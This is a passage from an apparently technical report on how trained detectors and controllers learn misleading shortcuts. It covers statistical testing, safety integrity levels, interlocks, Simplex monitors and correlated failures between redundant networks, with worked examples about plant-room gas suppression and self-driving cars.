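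In the same study, simpler filters for colour, size and confidence reduced false alarms on single images from 19.4 to 8.9 percent, but also reduced detection from 89.7 to 53.6 percent. Of the real fires that the filters discarded, the colour filter removed more than half. These figures don't show how the full system performs, because the filters were meant to work together with confirmation over time.

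Newer and much larger models have not solved the problem either. *AI4Fire* (2026) tested six general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 112 images of wildfire smoke and 112 clear ones. Without a comparison image of the same view, the models detected smoke in 51 to 64 percent of the smoke images and raised false alarms on at most 2.4 percent of the clear ones. With a comparison image, they detected 55 to 74 percent, but false alarms rose in four of the six models, to between 2.4 and 6 percent. Distant smoke over a forest is harder to see than smoke in a small room, so the models might do better in the plant room.

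### Accuracy at new sites

Training a network on one collection of images and testing it on others is the closest research equivalent to moving a detector to a new room. *Fire and Smoke Datasets in 20 Years* (Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) shows how different these collections are. One consists of 7,000 images from mobile phones, another of drone footage of a wildfire in Arizona, and many come from internet search engines. They also differ in quality and labelling, which makes it hard to compare programs across them.

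Hamdan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Open-Source Image and Video Dataset for Robust Wildfire Detection*, report strong results on datasets that their networks had not trained on. Their own dataset covers many parts of the world and includes fog and other difficult scenes without fire. They have an interest in showing that it works, but one would also expect training on such varied examples to reduce reliance on shortcuts.

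These findings don't give a detector's error rate in a plant room. The image collections mostly show outdoor fires, and accuracy can drop because two research groups labelled their images differently. To measure the error rate, an owner would need to test the detector in the room itself, with its lamps, reflections and maintenance work.

### A hypothetical release

Suppose the plant-room detector learned to rely on flickering orange light because the manufacturer lit all its test fires in a dark hall. A second program, the controller, uses the detector's estimate to decide when to release the gas. The controller learned by trial and error in a simulator that deducted points for property damage.

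In the simulator, a fire does one point of damage every second and a needless release costs five points for new gas. If the controller waits 30 seconds and the fire is real, it loses 30 points. If there is no fire, waiting saves it five points, assuming that by then the detector has recognised its mistake. Releasing the gas at once therefore scores better when

30p > 5(1 − p),

where p is the probability of fire. This holds whenever p is above 5/35, or about 14 percent. A person would use those 30 seconds to leave, but the simulator contains no people, so the controller gains nothing by giving them time. This is the fault in the loss table that leaves out the occupied room.

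One evening a technician switches off the main lights to weld a bracket. The detector estimates a 90 percent probability of fire, and the controller releases the gas without waiting. The technician has not locked the cylinders shut because he isn't working on the fire system. He can't see the door through the cloud of gas, and he collapses before reaching it.

Some of these steps have much better evidence than others.

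| Step | Evidence | Supposition |
|---|---|---|
| The detector learned the look of test fires | Camera-based fire detectors mistake lamps for fire | That this particular shortcut caused the error |
| Welding sets off the detector | Welding torches and maintenance work have set off conventional systems | That the trained detector would react in the same way |
| The controller ignores the need to escape | Published rewards for driving programs gave too little weight to crashes | That anyone would train a release controller this way and let it set the delay |
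| The gas is released with no lock-out in place | Workers in Idaho relied on a software setting instead | That the same site would also have the faulty controller |
| The technician fails to get out | Five of the 13 workers in Idaho collapsed inside | That he would fare as badly in a smaller room |

The controller is the least plausible part of the scenario. A fire engineer would say that nobody should let a trained program shorten the evacuation delay, and US workplace rules require a warning long enough for people to leave. Rules alone do not prevent such an accident, since the Idaho system also broke rules about alarms and lock-outs. But it is easier to imagine designers leaving an alarm out of their drawings than a manufacturer selling a controller trained in a simulator that contained no people.

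A more realistic system would connect the trained detector to a conventional panel. The welder's torch would still trigger the release, but an alarm would sound first and the technician would have perhaps 30 seconds to leave. He would be hurt only if something else went wrong, for example if his ear protection blocked the alarm or someone had left equipment in front of the door. Repeated false alarms could make an injury more likely, because people who have left the room for nothing several times may not hurry the next time.

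They may also lead the owner to switch off automatic release. If a cable then smoulders at night, nobody is there to release the gas by hand. Even with automatic release on, the gas could stay in its tanks if the detector responded only to flames, and firefighters might then arrive at a much larger fire.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the standard that classes false activations as safe failures, grades safety functions by how rarely they fail when needed. It uses the average probability of such a failure for functions that act no more than about once a year, such as fire suppression, and the number of dangerous failures per hour for those that act often or continuously.

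| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

The required level depends on the risk. If a plant room has a fire once every 20 years and the owner will accept one unsuppressed fire every 10,000 years, the system may fail to suppress at most 20 in 10,000 fires, or 1 in 500, which requires level 2.

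YOLOv8n missed 0.9 percent of the fire and smoke images at its strictest setting. It would be misleading to equate that rate with level 2 as well, because an image is not the same as a fire in a particular room, and the level covers the whole safety function, including the panel, valves and pipes. At the same setting, the network also raised false alarms on 9.2 percent of the harmless images, and false alarms don't count against the level. A system could therefore reach level 3 and still release gas twice a year while the technician is inside. To prevent this, the designers would have to define "do not release gas while someone is inside" as a second safety function with its own level.

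The probabilities in the table also leave out most of what could go wrong with a trained program. Engineers calculate them from random hardware failures, such as a valve that sticks or a relay that burns out. IEC 61508 handles design mistakes separately, requiring stricter methods of development and checking at higher levels. A shortcut counts as a design mistake because it produces the same error every time the same conditions occur. The defect in the Idaho panel was also a design mistake, and no calculation of component wear would have revealed it.

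The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 has very little on AI. A table of software techniques lists the use of artificial intelligence to correct faults and marks it "not recommended" at safety integrity levels 2, 3 and 4, although a designer can still justify the technique to the assessor. That entry wasn't written for trained smoke detectors. They face a larger obstacle because the standard calls for developers to trace software back to written requirements, and no one can write down the rule that a trained network should follow. Newer standards deal with AI more directly.

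### When the shutdown is the hazard

In many industrial plants, the usual response to danger is to stop the process, which is called a trip. In some chemical reactors, a trip at the wrong moment is dangerous, although engineers often regard unnecessary trips as expensive but safe.

The 1976 accident near Seveso, Italy, shows how shutting down a process can be dangerous. Workers at a chemical plant stopped a batch before it was finished because the weekend was starting. They turned off the heat and the stirrer and went home. The reactor's upper wall was still hot, and without stirring, it overheated the top layer of liquid and started a runaway reaction. Some hours later, a safety disc burst and released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic chemical, over nearby towns. Workers made the decision to stop, but an automatic safety shutdown that turned off the heat and the stirrer at the same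 stage could have had the same result.

Suppose a similar plant installs a trained program that listens to the reactor and trips it when the sound suggests a leak. Leaks that need a trip happen once in 20 years, and each one that the program misses leads to a major release. An unnecessary trip leads to a runaway reaction one time in a thousand. The plant can choose between two action thresholds, with these invented results:

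| | Higher threshold (level 2) | Lower threshold (level 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of leaks missed | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Unnecessary trips a year | 2 | 6 |
| Releases from missed leaks, per year | 0.00025 | 0.000025 |
| Releases from unnecessary trips, per year | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| Total releases per year | 0.00225 | 0.006025 |

Lowering the threshold improves the safety integrity level but makes a release nearly three times as likely. IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants, calls for designers to specify how many unnecessary trips they will allow. That number has to reflect the danger of a trip as well as its cost.

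A shortcut could make the unnecessary trips happen when they are most dangerous. If the recordings of leaks all came from old reactors with noisy stirrers, the program might learn to treat stirrer noise as a sign of a leak. The stirrer is loudest when the mixture is thick, and in some processes that may be when stopping the stirrer is most dangerous. Each of the two trips a year would then carry a risk much higher than one in a thousand. To estimate that risk, the engineers would need to know when in the batch the unnecessary trips occur, as well as how many occur each year.

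## What testing can show about a learned rule

Evidence of a shortcut has to come from testing the trained system, because calculations of component wear can't reveal one. The simplest test is to run the system on many cases like those expected in use and count the failures. If there are none, we can calculate a statistical upper limit on the failure rate. But that limit doesn't apply when real cases differ from the test cases, which is when shortcuts cause harm.

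### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose a fire detector misses a fraction p of fires. If the fires are independent, it has a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of catching n of them in a row. For 95 percent confidence, the engineer needs a test that a detector this bad would pass at most 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small,

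n ≈ 3/p.

The detector must catch about 300 test fires without a miss to support a claim that it misses fewer than one fire in 100. For one in 1,000, it must catch 3,000. In the plant room, where one miss in 500 would be tolerable, it must catch 1,500. A room with one real fire every 20 years would take 30,000 years to have that many, so the manufacturer has to set fires for the test. If the test plan allows for one miss, it needs nearly 2,400 fires, or about 4.7 divided by the tolerable miss rate.

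The 95 percent is the probability that the test rejects a detector that misses exactly one fire in 500, not the probability that a detector that passes is good enough. If 20 manufacturers each submitted a detector with that miss rate, about one detector would pass.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. That would take 100 test cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same cars. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a fleet could show that its injury rate is no higher by driving about 4 million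 miles without one.

Fleets have since grown. Waymo's November 2026 recalls covered 4,488 cars, which at Kalra and Paddock's pace would drive 275 million miles in under four months. But these cars are already in service, so the public bears the risk that the test was meant to rule out beforehand. The software also keeps changing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that test miles support a reliability claim only if the same version drove them. Waymo's school bus error began with a single release, so miles driven before that release could not have revealed it.

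### Limits known since the 1990s

Engineers faced this problem in aircraft long before they faced it in cars. A commonly quoted requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, testers would wait more than a million years to see a failure if they ran one copy of the system, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

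Testers could instead fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experimental program whose failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs to fewer than one in a thousand over the first six faults. If that trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aircraft requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

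Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why progress slows down. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so the ones that remain are rare and removing them improves the system only slightly. They also show how little a clean record proves by itself. If an observer knows nothing else about a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing, then

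probability of running a further time t without failing = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for a year without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another year, and only a 1 in 11 chance of lasting ten more.

Statistical testing can still be useful despite these limits. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complain that people cite their earlier paper as setting a fixed numerical limit, which it did not. The claims a test can support depend on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for. Fifteen hundred test fires are expensive but possible. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very difficult.

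### Evidence from before the test

Anyone who tests a system knows something about how it was built. Bayesian methods use that knowledge to set a prior, which is how likely the assessor thinks each possible failure rate is before testing, and then update the prior with the test results.

Assessors can seldom justify a complete prior distribution for a system's failure probability. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies conservative Bayesian inference to self-driving cars. This method requires only a partial prior, such as 90 percent confidence that the failure probability is at most one in 10,000. It then uses the prior that gives the least favourable result among all those consistent with that statement.

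In the simplest case, let θ be the assessor's confidence that the failure probability is at most ε. The least favourable prior puts a good system exactly at ε and a bad one just above the target p, where it is most likely to pass unnoticed. After n trials without a failure, confidence that the system meets the target is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

With θ = 0.9, ε = 1/10,000 and p = 1/1,000, this reaches 95 percent confidence after about 830 trials instead of 3,000. With θ = 0.5, it takes about 3,270. Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, see a substantial advantage for cars whose design justifies strong expectations of safety. The smaller number of trials is only as well justified as the 90 percent figure for θ.

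A company's record is one possible source of evidence about its next product. If its last ten products all met their targets and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of 11/12, or 92 percent, that the next one will too. The formula assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini note that software engineers have no convincing way to measure resemblance. The assumption is particularly doubtful for a trained network, because its shortcuts come from coincidences in its own training data. If a manufacturer trained its new fire detector on footage in which every fire was in a dark hall, the success of ten earlier detectors trained on other footage is little evidence that the new one will work.

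A similar problem arises when an assessor applies evidence from one set of conditions to another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a car that has driven safely in winter and is about to drive in summer. The assessor first states how confident they are that summer driving is at least as safe as winter driving. The method treats that confidence as a constraint and calculates the most cautious estimate of how sure the assessor can be that the car meets its safety target in summer. High confidence that summer is no more dangerous would be reasonable for a human driver, but a car that learned to recognise pedestrians partly by their heavy coats could do worse in summer, even on dry roads in perfect light.

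Companies usually begin with a small fleet and expand if nothing surprising happens. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes an argument that this gradual approach is inevitable, because any claim of extreme reliability has a real chance of being wrong. Starting small limits how many people are exposed while the claim is uncertain. It doesn't help much if the expansion takes the cars into unfamiliar conditions, as happened when Waymo's cars moved onto freeways.

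### Why a shortcut defeats the calculation

The 3/p rule assumes that the test cases are a fair sample of use. Suppose that 1 percent of use takes place in conditions absent from the tests, such as streets without painted crossings, and that the system errs in 30 percent of those cases. Then

failure rate in use = 0.99 × rate in tested conditions + 0.01 × 0.30 ≥ 0.003.

The system could pass 3,000 tests, which would seem to show a failure rate below one in a thousand, even though its true rate was three in a thousand. After a million tests without a failure, the apparent limit would be three in a million, but the true rate would be at least a thousand times higher. Running more tests of the same kind lowers the apparent limit without correcting the error.

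The statistics are sound, but the 3,000 tests were not a fair sample of use. If they had been, about 30 of them would have come from the missing conditions, and about nine of those would have failed. The chance of seeing no failures would have been about 1 in 8,000.

An assessor who knows only that 1 percent of use is untested has to allow for the system failing every time there. After 3,000 clean tests, the upper limit on its failure rate is then about 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011, or one in 90. Sixty clean tests in the missing conditions would show that the system fails there less than 5 percent of the time, which would cut their contribution to the limit from 0.01 to 0.0005. A system that errs in 30 percent of these cases would be very unlikely to pass all sixty, since even ten tests would expose it 97 percent of the time. Finding out which conditions are missing therefore takes more work than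 testing them.

Tests can also provide less evidence than their number suggests when they repeat one another. Three thousand clips from ten plant rooms are not 3,000 independent trials if the program's success depends mainly on how each room is lit. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the conservative Bayesian method to outcomes that may depend on one another. An assessor who uses this extension also needs a justified belief about that dependence.

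### Tests that separate the two rules

If engineers suspect that a system relies on a particular cue, they can build test cases in which the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. They can do this in two ways, which reveal different errors.

| System | Keep the cause, change the cue | Keep the cue, change the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Car | A person crossing where there are no stripes | A cardboard box lying on painted stripes |
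| Drone | An army truck without netting | A farmer's lorry under netting |
| Plant room | A cable smouldering under bright lights | Welding in a dim room |

In the middle column, a system that relies on the cue misses something it should have detected, and in the right-hand column it reacts to something harmless. A program could pass one kind of test and fail the other, for example if it reports a person only when it detects both stripes and a human shape.

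Matched pairs make such tests more sensitive. An engineer might start with 200 pictures in which the detector finds every person on a crossing, then paint out the stripes. If the detector now misses 60 people, the stripes probably matter. But the editing may have confused the detector, so the engineer should also paint over an equally large piece of plain road in a copy of each original picture. If that makes the detector miss five people, the stripes account for roughly 55 of the 60 misses.

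Holding out whole sites can reveal a shortcut even when nobody knows which cue the network is using. Suppose the footage comes from 20 plant rooms. The usual method shuffles all the clips before splitting them, so every room appears in both the training set and the test set. A stricter method trains the network on 19 rooms, tests it on the twentieth, and repeats this until every room has been the test room once. Testing the pneumonia classifier this way would expose its reliance on recognising hospitals, because the metal tokens it learned from the training hospitals wouldn't help it at a new one.

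Each room, rather than each clip, now counts as one test. If all 20 rooms pass, the exact version of the 3/p rule shows only that fewer than about 14 percent of similar rooms would fail. Showing that fewer than 1 percent would fail takes about 300 rooms. If every manufacturer films its test fires in the dark, a detector that relies on darkness will pass at every site.

### An audit of a driving planner

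In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether SparseDrive, a public driving planner that learned by imitating people, relies on irrelevant objects. They used 81 frames from nuScenes, a collection of real driving recordings, in which the software had detected 4,016 objects such as cars and pedestrians. They deleted each object in turn from the planner's input, ran the planner again, and measured how much the planned path changed.

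They then compared this influence with a physical estimate of whether the object could matter:

relevance = detection confidence × (path overlap or collision urgency, whichever is larger) × a weight for the type of object.

Path overlap measures whether the object is in the car's way or heading there, and urgency rises as a collision gets closer. An object with a large influence but low relevance is suspect. Because relevance comes from geometry, a coincidence in the training data can't make a roadside object seem relevant.

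Deleting a relevant object changed the plan by 4.6 percent on average, about 9.5 times the 0.5 percent change from deleting an irrelevant one. SparseDrive therefore relies mostly on relevant objects. But deleting the most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the plan by 4.8 percent on average, an effect Guo and colleagues consider occasionally severe. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it compares the largest of dozens of values in a frame with an average, and the largest will be high partly because there are so many values.

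Guo and colleagues next hid the suspect objects, about 1.6 per frame, from the planner. The average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path rose from 0.89 to 0.96 metres, and the collision rate rose from zero to 0.08 percent. They conclude that a planner's reliance on irrelevant objects has little effect on these standard measures. A developer who relied on them would judge the planner to be slightly worse after the change.

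The conclusion is probably right, but this experiment supports it only weakly. The researchers' own measure of stability also barely moved, from 0.887 to 0.896, so hiding the objects may not have changed much. An earlier study they cite supports the conclusion better, because it found that the standard scores hardly change even when the planner loses its view of the surroundings.

The audit also depends on its definition of relevance. By that definition, a child standing on the pavement has almost no relevance until she moves towards the road, though a careful driver would slow down for her. And the audit covers only objects that the detector reports, so if a shortcut makes the detector overlook the man with the handcart, he is not among the 4,016.

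Real recordings don't come with a list of the planner's shortcuts, so Guo and colleagues also built a simple artificial planner with two known ones. It braked for roadside mailboxes in all conditions and for billboards only in sunshine. They then compared four ways of finding these shortcuts in 400 artificial scenes:

| The method flags an object if | Flags that were correct | Shortcut objects found |
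|---|---|---|
| It has a large influence | 34% | 92% |
| It is physically irrelevant | 19% | 91% |
| Its type has a large influence that varies between conditions | 11% | 20% |
| It has a large influence and is physically irrelevant | 95% | 89% |

The third method, which uses the same idea as holding out sites, missed the mailboxes because the planner braked for them in all conditions. It also wrongly flagged pedestrians, because the planner was more cautious around them at night, as it should be.

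The combined method's success should be discounted somewhat, because the same researchers designed the method and the shortcuts, and because both shortcuts involved objects beside the road, which geometry can easily rule out. Painted stripes would be much harder to rule out this way because they lie in the car's path.

### What heat maps, simulators and repairs miss

An attribution map, often called a heat map, highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced a network's answer. It can reveal a cue nobody suspected, such as a watermark in the corner. But influence alone doesn't show that a cue is wrong. If the map highlights both a man and the stripes under his feet, an engineer still has to find out whether the network would recognise him without the stripes.

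Guo and colleagues' first method works on the same principle, and about two-thirds of its flags were wrong. When the researchers hid every object it flagged, the planner's rate of correct responses to real hazards fell from 69 to 17 percent.

In a simulator, engineers can separate a cue from its cause thousands of times without endangering anyone, for example by placing the same handcart on a striped road and a plain one, at noon and at dusk. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that fast computers make large numbers of trials practical, but warned that testers must then ask whether the simulator and the program that judges the results are correct. If the simulated pedestrians always use crossings, a billion simulated miles will not reveal the stripe shortcut. If the judging program uses the same faulty detector as the car, it will record a collision with the man as a collision with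 debris.

Once engineers know the cue, they can try to remove the network's reliance on it. *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to do this with networks that classify skin lesions. In the data, half of the harmless lesions appeared with a coloured bandage, but only 0.5 percent of the malignant ones did, so a network could learn to treat a bandage as a sign that a lesion is harmless. The researchers trained a second, small network to split the first network's internal signals into simpler components, then silenced the 1 percent of components that corresponded most closely with bandages.

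The dangerous cases are malignant lesions with a bandage. These are the percentages that each network classified correctly, with the number of labelled examples the method used from each of four groups of images:

| Network | Before | After, 25 examples | After, 200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 33.5% | 74.9% | 74.8% |
| AlexNet | 38.6% | 52.8% | 58.9% |

The improvement is large for ResNet50, and its average accuracy over all four groups also rose, from about 72 to 83 percent. But ResNet50 still got a quarter of the dangerous cases wrong, and AlexNet about two-fifths. With 200 examples per group, two older methods did better on AlexNet, at about 66 percent. The test set had only 100 images per group, so all these figures could be off by several points.

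The method also needs images labelled as having a bandage or not, so it can't remove a shortcut that nobody has noticed.

A repair can also look better than it is. Guo and colleagues produced their most stable planners by hiding everything that was physically irrelevant, which removed 67 percent of all objects. The planner had never relied on nearly three-quarters of the removed objects. A planner that ignores the whole scene would be perfectly stable, so testers also need to check how a repaired planner responds to real hazards. A repair also creates a new version of the software. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix can make a system less reliable by an unlimited amount, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without failures.

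### Cues that nobody thought of

This kind of testing is limited because nobody can list every cue a network might use, and some patterns that predict the label may not have a name.

Software can search for some cues without being given a list of them. In *Patch Shortcuts*, Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues (2021) examined a network that reported with 97.5 percent accuracy whether a street picture contained a car. They treated it as a black box, as the buyer of a commercial component might have to. They trained a second network that judges a picture by adding up evidence from small patches, and looked at which patches counted as evidence for a car. They kept the strongest patches that contained no part of a car as candidate cues. These included pieces of rubbish bins, kerbs and buildings.

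The researchers then pasted each patch into other positions in the same picture, which contained no car, and checked whether the sealed network now reported a car. They found that these patches significantly influenced its answers. However, the search needed pictures in which someone had already outlined every object, and a network that looks only at small patches won't detect a cue that depends on the whole scene, such as dim lighting.

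A safety claim also doesn't require a complete list. The assessor has to limit how much harm unknown cues could cause, partly by finding out how much of real use the tests cover. Suppose engineers record 3,000 real demands and find that all fall within tested conditions. By the 3/p rule, less than about one demand in a thousand then falls outside those conditions, as long as use doesn't change. Restricting where the system operates can reduce that share further.

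This calculation depends on people recognising untested conditions. If they don't realise that lighting matters, they will record the welder's evening in the plant room as an ordinary one. The true limit is therefore always somewhat looser than the calculated one, and no one can work out the difference from the same records.

Engineers can also list the situations in which releasing the gas would kill someone, mainly when a person is in the room. That list is much shorter than a list of everything that might make the program report a fire, which they couldn't complete. They can then test whether the complete system ever releases gas with a dummy in the room, using real fires, false fires and deliberately odd lighting, without knowing which cue the network has learned.

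## Limiting the damage a wrong output can do

Engineers who can't find every cue a network has learned can still stop some of its wrong outputs before they hurt anyone. The fourth premise of the argument for harm is that nothing stops the wrong output in time. A protection layer is a separate device, rule or person that can stop a wrong output. It has to keep working when the network fails, but it doesn't have to detect why the output is wrong.

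### Interlocks and hard limits

An interlock makes an action impossible while some condition holds. In the plant room, everyone who enters could take a key from a board, and the gas cylinder valves would stay locked until every key was back. No gas would then come out even if the detector reported a fire with 99 percent confidence while the technician was welding.

A hard limit restricts what the trained software can command. A car could have a fixed top speed of 30 km/h on streets where parked vans hide the pavement, and a drone could have a circuit that blocks its weapon outside a marked area.

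These devices work only if the condition is easy to measure, such as a key in a slot, a speed or a position. No switch can sense whether a lorry belongs to a farmer. Interlocks can also fail. If the technician takes his key home, the room has no fire suppression until someone notices. If a colleague follows him in without taking a key, the colleague has no protection from the gas once the technician leaves and puts his key back.

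### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture lets a system use a controller that nobody can fully verify. Engineers first proposed it for testing new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It combines a high-performance controller that has no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches to the safe one when danger approaches.

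*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller only has to keep the system safe, or make it safe again, within the conditions for which engineers have verified it. A car's safe controller might only brake.

Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond and then slow the car by 7 metres per second squared, it needs

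13.9 × 0.3 + 13.9² / (2 × 7) ≈ 18 metres

to stop. The monitor could therefore switch to the safe controller whenever radar measures a solid object in the car's path within 20 metres. If the man with the handcart steps out 25 metres ahead and the trained software dismisses him as debris, the car still stops about two metres short of him. If he steps out 10 metres ahead, it hits him at about 38 km/h instead of 50.

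The monitor works because it measures distance and doesn't use the trained detector's label. If it took its list of obstacles from the detector, it would depend on the same shortcut. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore applies the design to perception as well as control. Because the monitor ignores labels, the car may also brake hard for a harmless steel plate on the road.

Simplex helps less with target selection. A simple controller can fly a drone home, but no simple monitor can determine when civilians are close enough that it should. One research system for landing drones converts a network's detections into symbols with probabilities, then applies safety rules to them before the drone lands. Engineers can check the rules, but the rules still depend on what the network detects.

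### Two layers with a common cause

If two layers each fail once in 100 demands and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 10,000. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) applies this argument to self-driving cars. It criticises designs that merge cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a single channel, because the car then depends on all of them. It proposes combining independent subsystems that could each drive the car safely, one of them using only radar and lidar.

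Suppose instead that 10 percent of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables both. Then

joint failure rate = 0.10 × 0.01 + (0.90 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011,

or about one in a thousand. A small common cause has made the pair roughly ten times less reliable than the simple multiplication suggests.

| Layers, each failing once in 100 | Failures with a common cause | All layers fail together |
|---|---|---|
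| Two | None | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two | 1% | 1 in 5,000 |
| Two | 10% | 1 in 900 |
| Three | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |

Adding a third layer with the same weakness barely helps. It is much more useful to remove the common cause.

Running identical copies of a program gives the least protection, because they all contain the same faults. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work, notes that such faults are the main concern about common-cause failure in digital nuclear controls, and that the established defence is to use different designs. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) suggests that the differences could come from using separate organisations, development processes or technologies.

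Sensors that work on different physical principles can fail separately. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of direct sunlight, which can blind a camera while radar keeps measuring distances. But it warns that this protection can fail when software freezes or delays the data before the car combines it, or when bad weather coincides with a worn or misaligned sensor.

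Something in the scene can also make several sensors wrong together. Welding gives off light, heat and fumes, so a camera, a heat detector and a smoke detector could all report a fire even though they share no components. A sensor that detects people would be a better second layer because it measures something different.

### Networks that share a shortcut

Two networks often learn the same easy cue even when they have different designs and are trained separately, so they may be less independent than they seem. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained three very different kinds of network on pictures of simple shapes in which several features, such as colour, shape and size, each predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on pictures in which those features pointed to different labels, to find out which feature each network had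 learned.

All three kinds of network relied mainly on colour, and this preference barely varied over ten runs from different random starting points. Two of them ignored the other features almost completely. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, the networks relied on size instead. Scimeca and colleagues argue that networks tend to learn simple rules because far more settings of their adjustable numbers produce a simple rule than a complex one.

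Similarly, if two pedestrian detectors both learned to rely on painted stripes, having them vote would not help the man with the handcart. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports the same problem in an artificial task, where separately trained networks all relied on the simplest feature and made mistakes on the same examples. When several features were equally simple, though, the networks relied on different ones, and combining the networks helped.

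### How often networks fail together

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic measured how strongly the errors of image classifiers are correlated. Their paper, *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021), gives the approximation

joint failure rate ≈ ρp + p²,

where p is each network's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 is what independent networks would have, and 1 means they always fail together. With p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the answer is again about one in a thousand.

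The measured correlations were much higher. For pairs of networks that classified handwritten letters or small photographs, they ranged from 0.71 to 0.74 when both networks were trained on the same data. Training each network on separate data from the same collection reduced them to between 0.57 and 0.66. Using different network designs made almost no difference.

If two networks each erred once in 100 cases and their errors had a correlation of 0.7, they would fail together about once in 140 cases, so the second network would catch only three in ten of the first one's errors. The correlation comes from small networks with error rates of roughly 9 to 34 percent, and it could be different for a good pedestrian detector.

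Errors were most strongly correlated where the networks were most confident. The correlation was at least 0.99 in the eighth of the pictures with the least uncertainty and 0.23 to 0.45 in the eighth with the most. Some of the confident errors may be mistakes in the labels. But the result is still a reason to worry about shortcuts, because a network that relies on one can be confident and wrong.

Proving that two networks are independent enough also takes a lot of testing. To claim a joint failure rate of one in 10,000 from two networks that each fail once in 100 cases, an engineer has to show that their correlation is no more than about 0.01. By Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, that takes about 27,000 test cases even if the true correlation is zero, which is only slightly fewer than the 30,000 or so needed to test the pair directly by the 3/p rule.

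In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) used a driving simulator to compare running different object detection networks on one camera with running one network on several cameras. The table shows the average share of objects that every version got wrong, counting false detections as well as missed objects. No voting rule could correct these errors.

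| Versions | Different networks, one camera | One network, several cameras |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 9.6% | 15.5% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 9.7% |

Adding a second network halved the shared errors, but only about 3 percent would have remained if the two networks had failed independently. The second network helped as much as four extra cameras, which were all within 60 centimetres of the first and so had much the same view. The choice of networks also mattered, as YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n, two versions of the same detector family, shared errors on 15.6 percent of objects, compared with 7.1 percent for the best pair, FCOS and SSD.

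Redundancy can therefore be worthwhile even when failures are correlated. Failures are also correlated in conventional software. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-launch program, and the programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 AI-written programs in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 predicted by independence.

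Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. If the failures had been independent, voting would have cut the average to less than one. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Similarly, a coincidence in training examples could affect every network that learns from them.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

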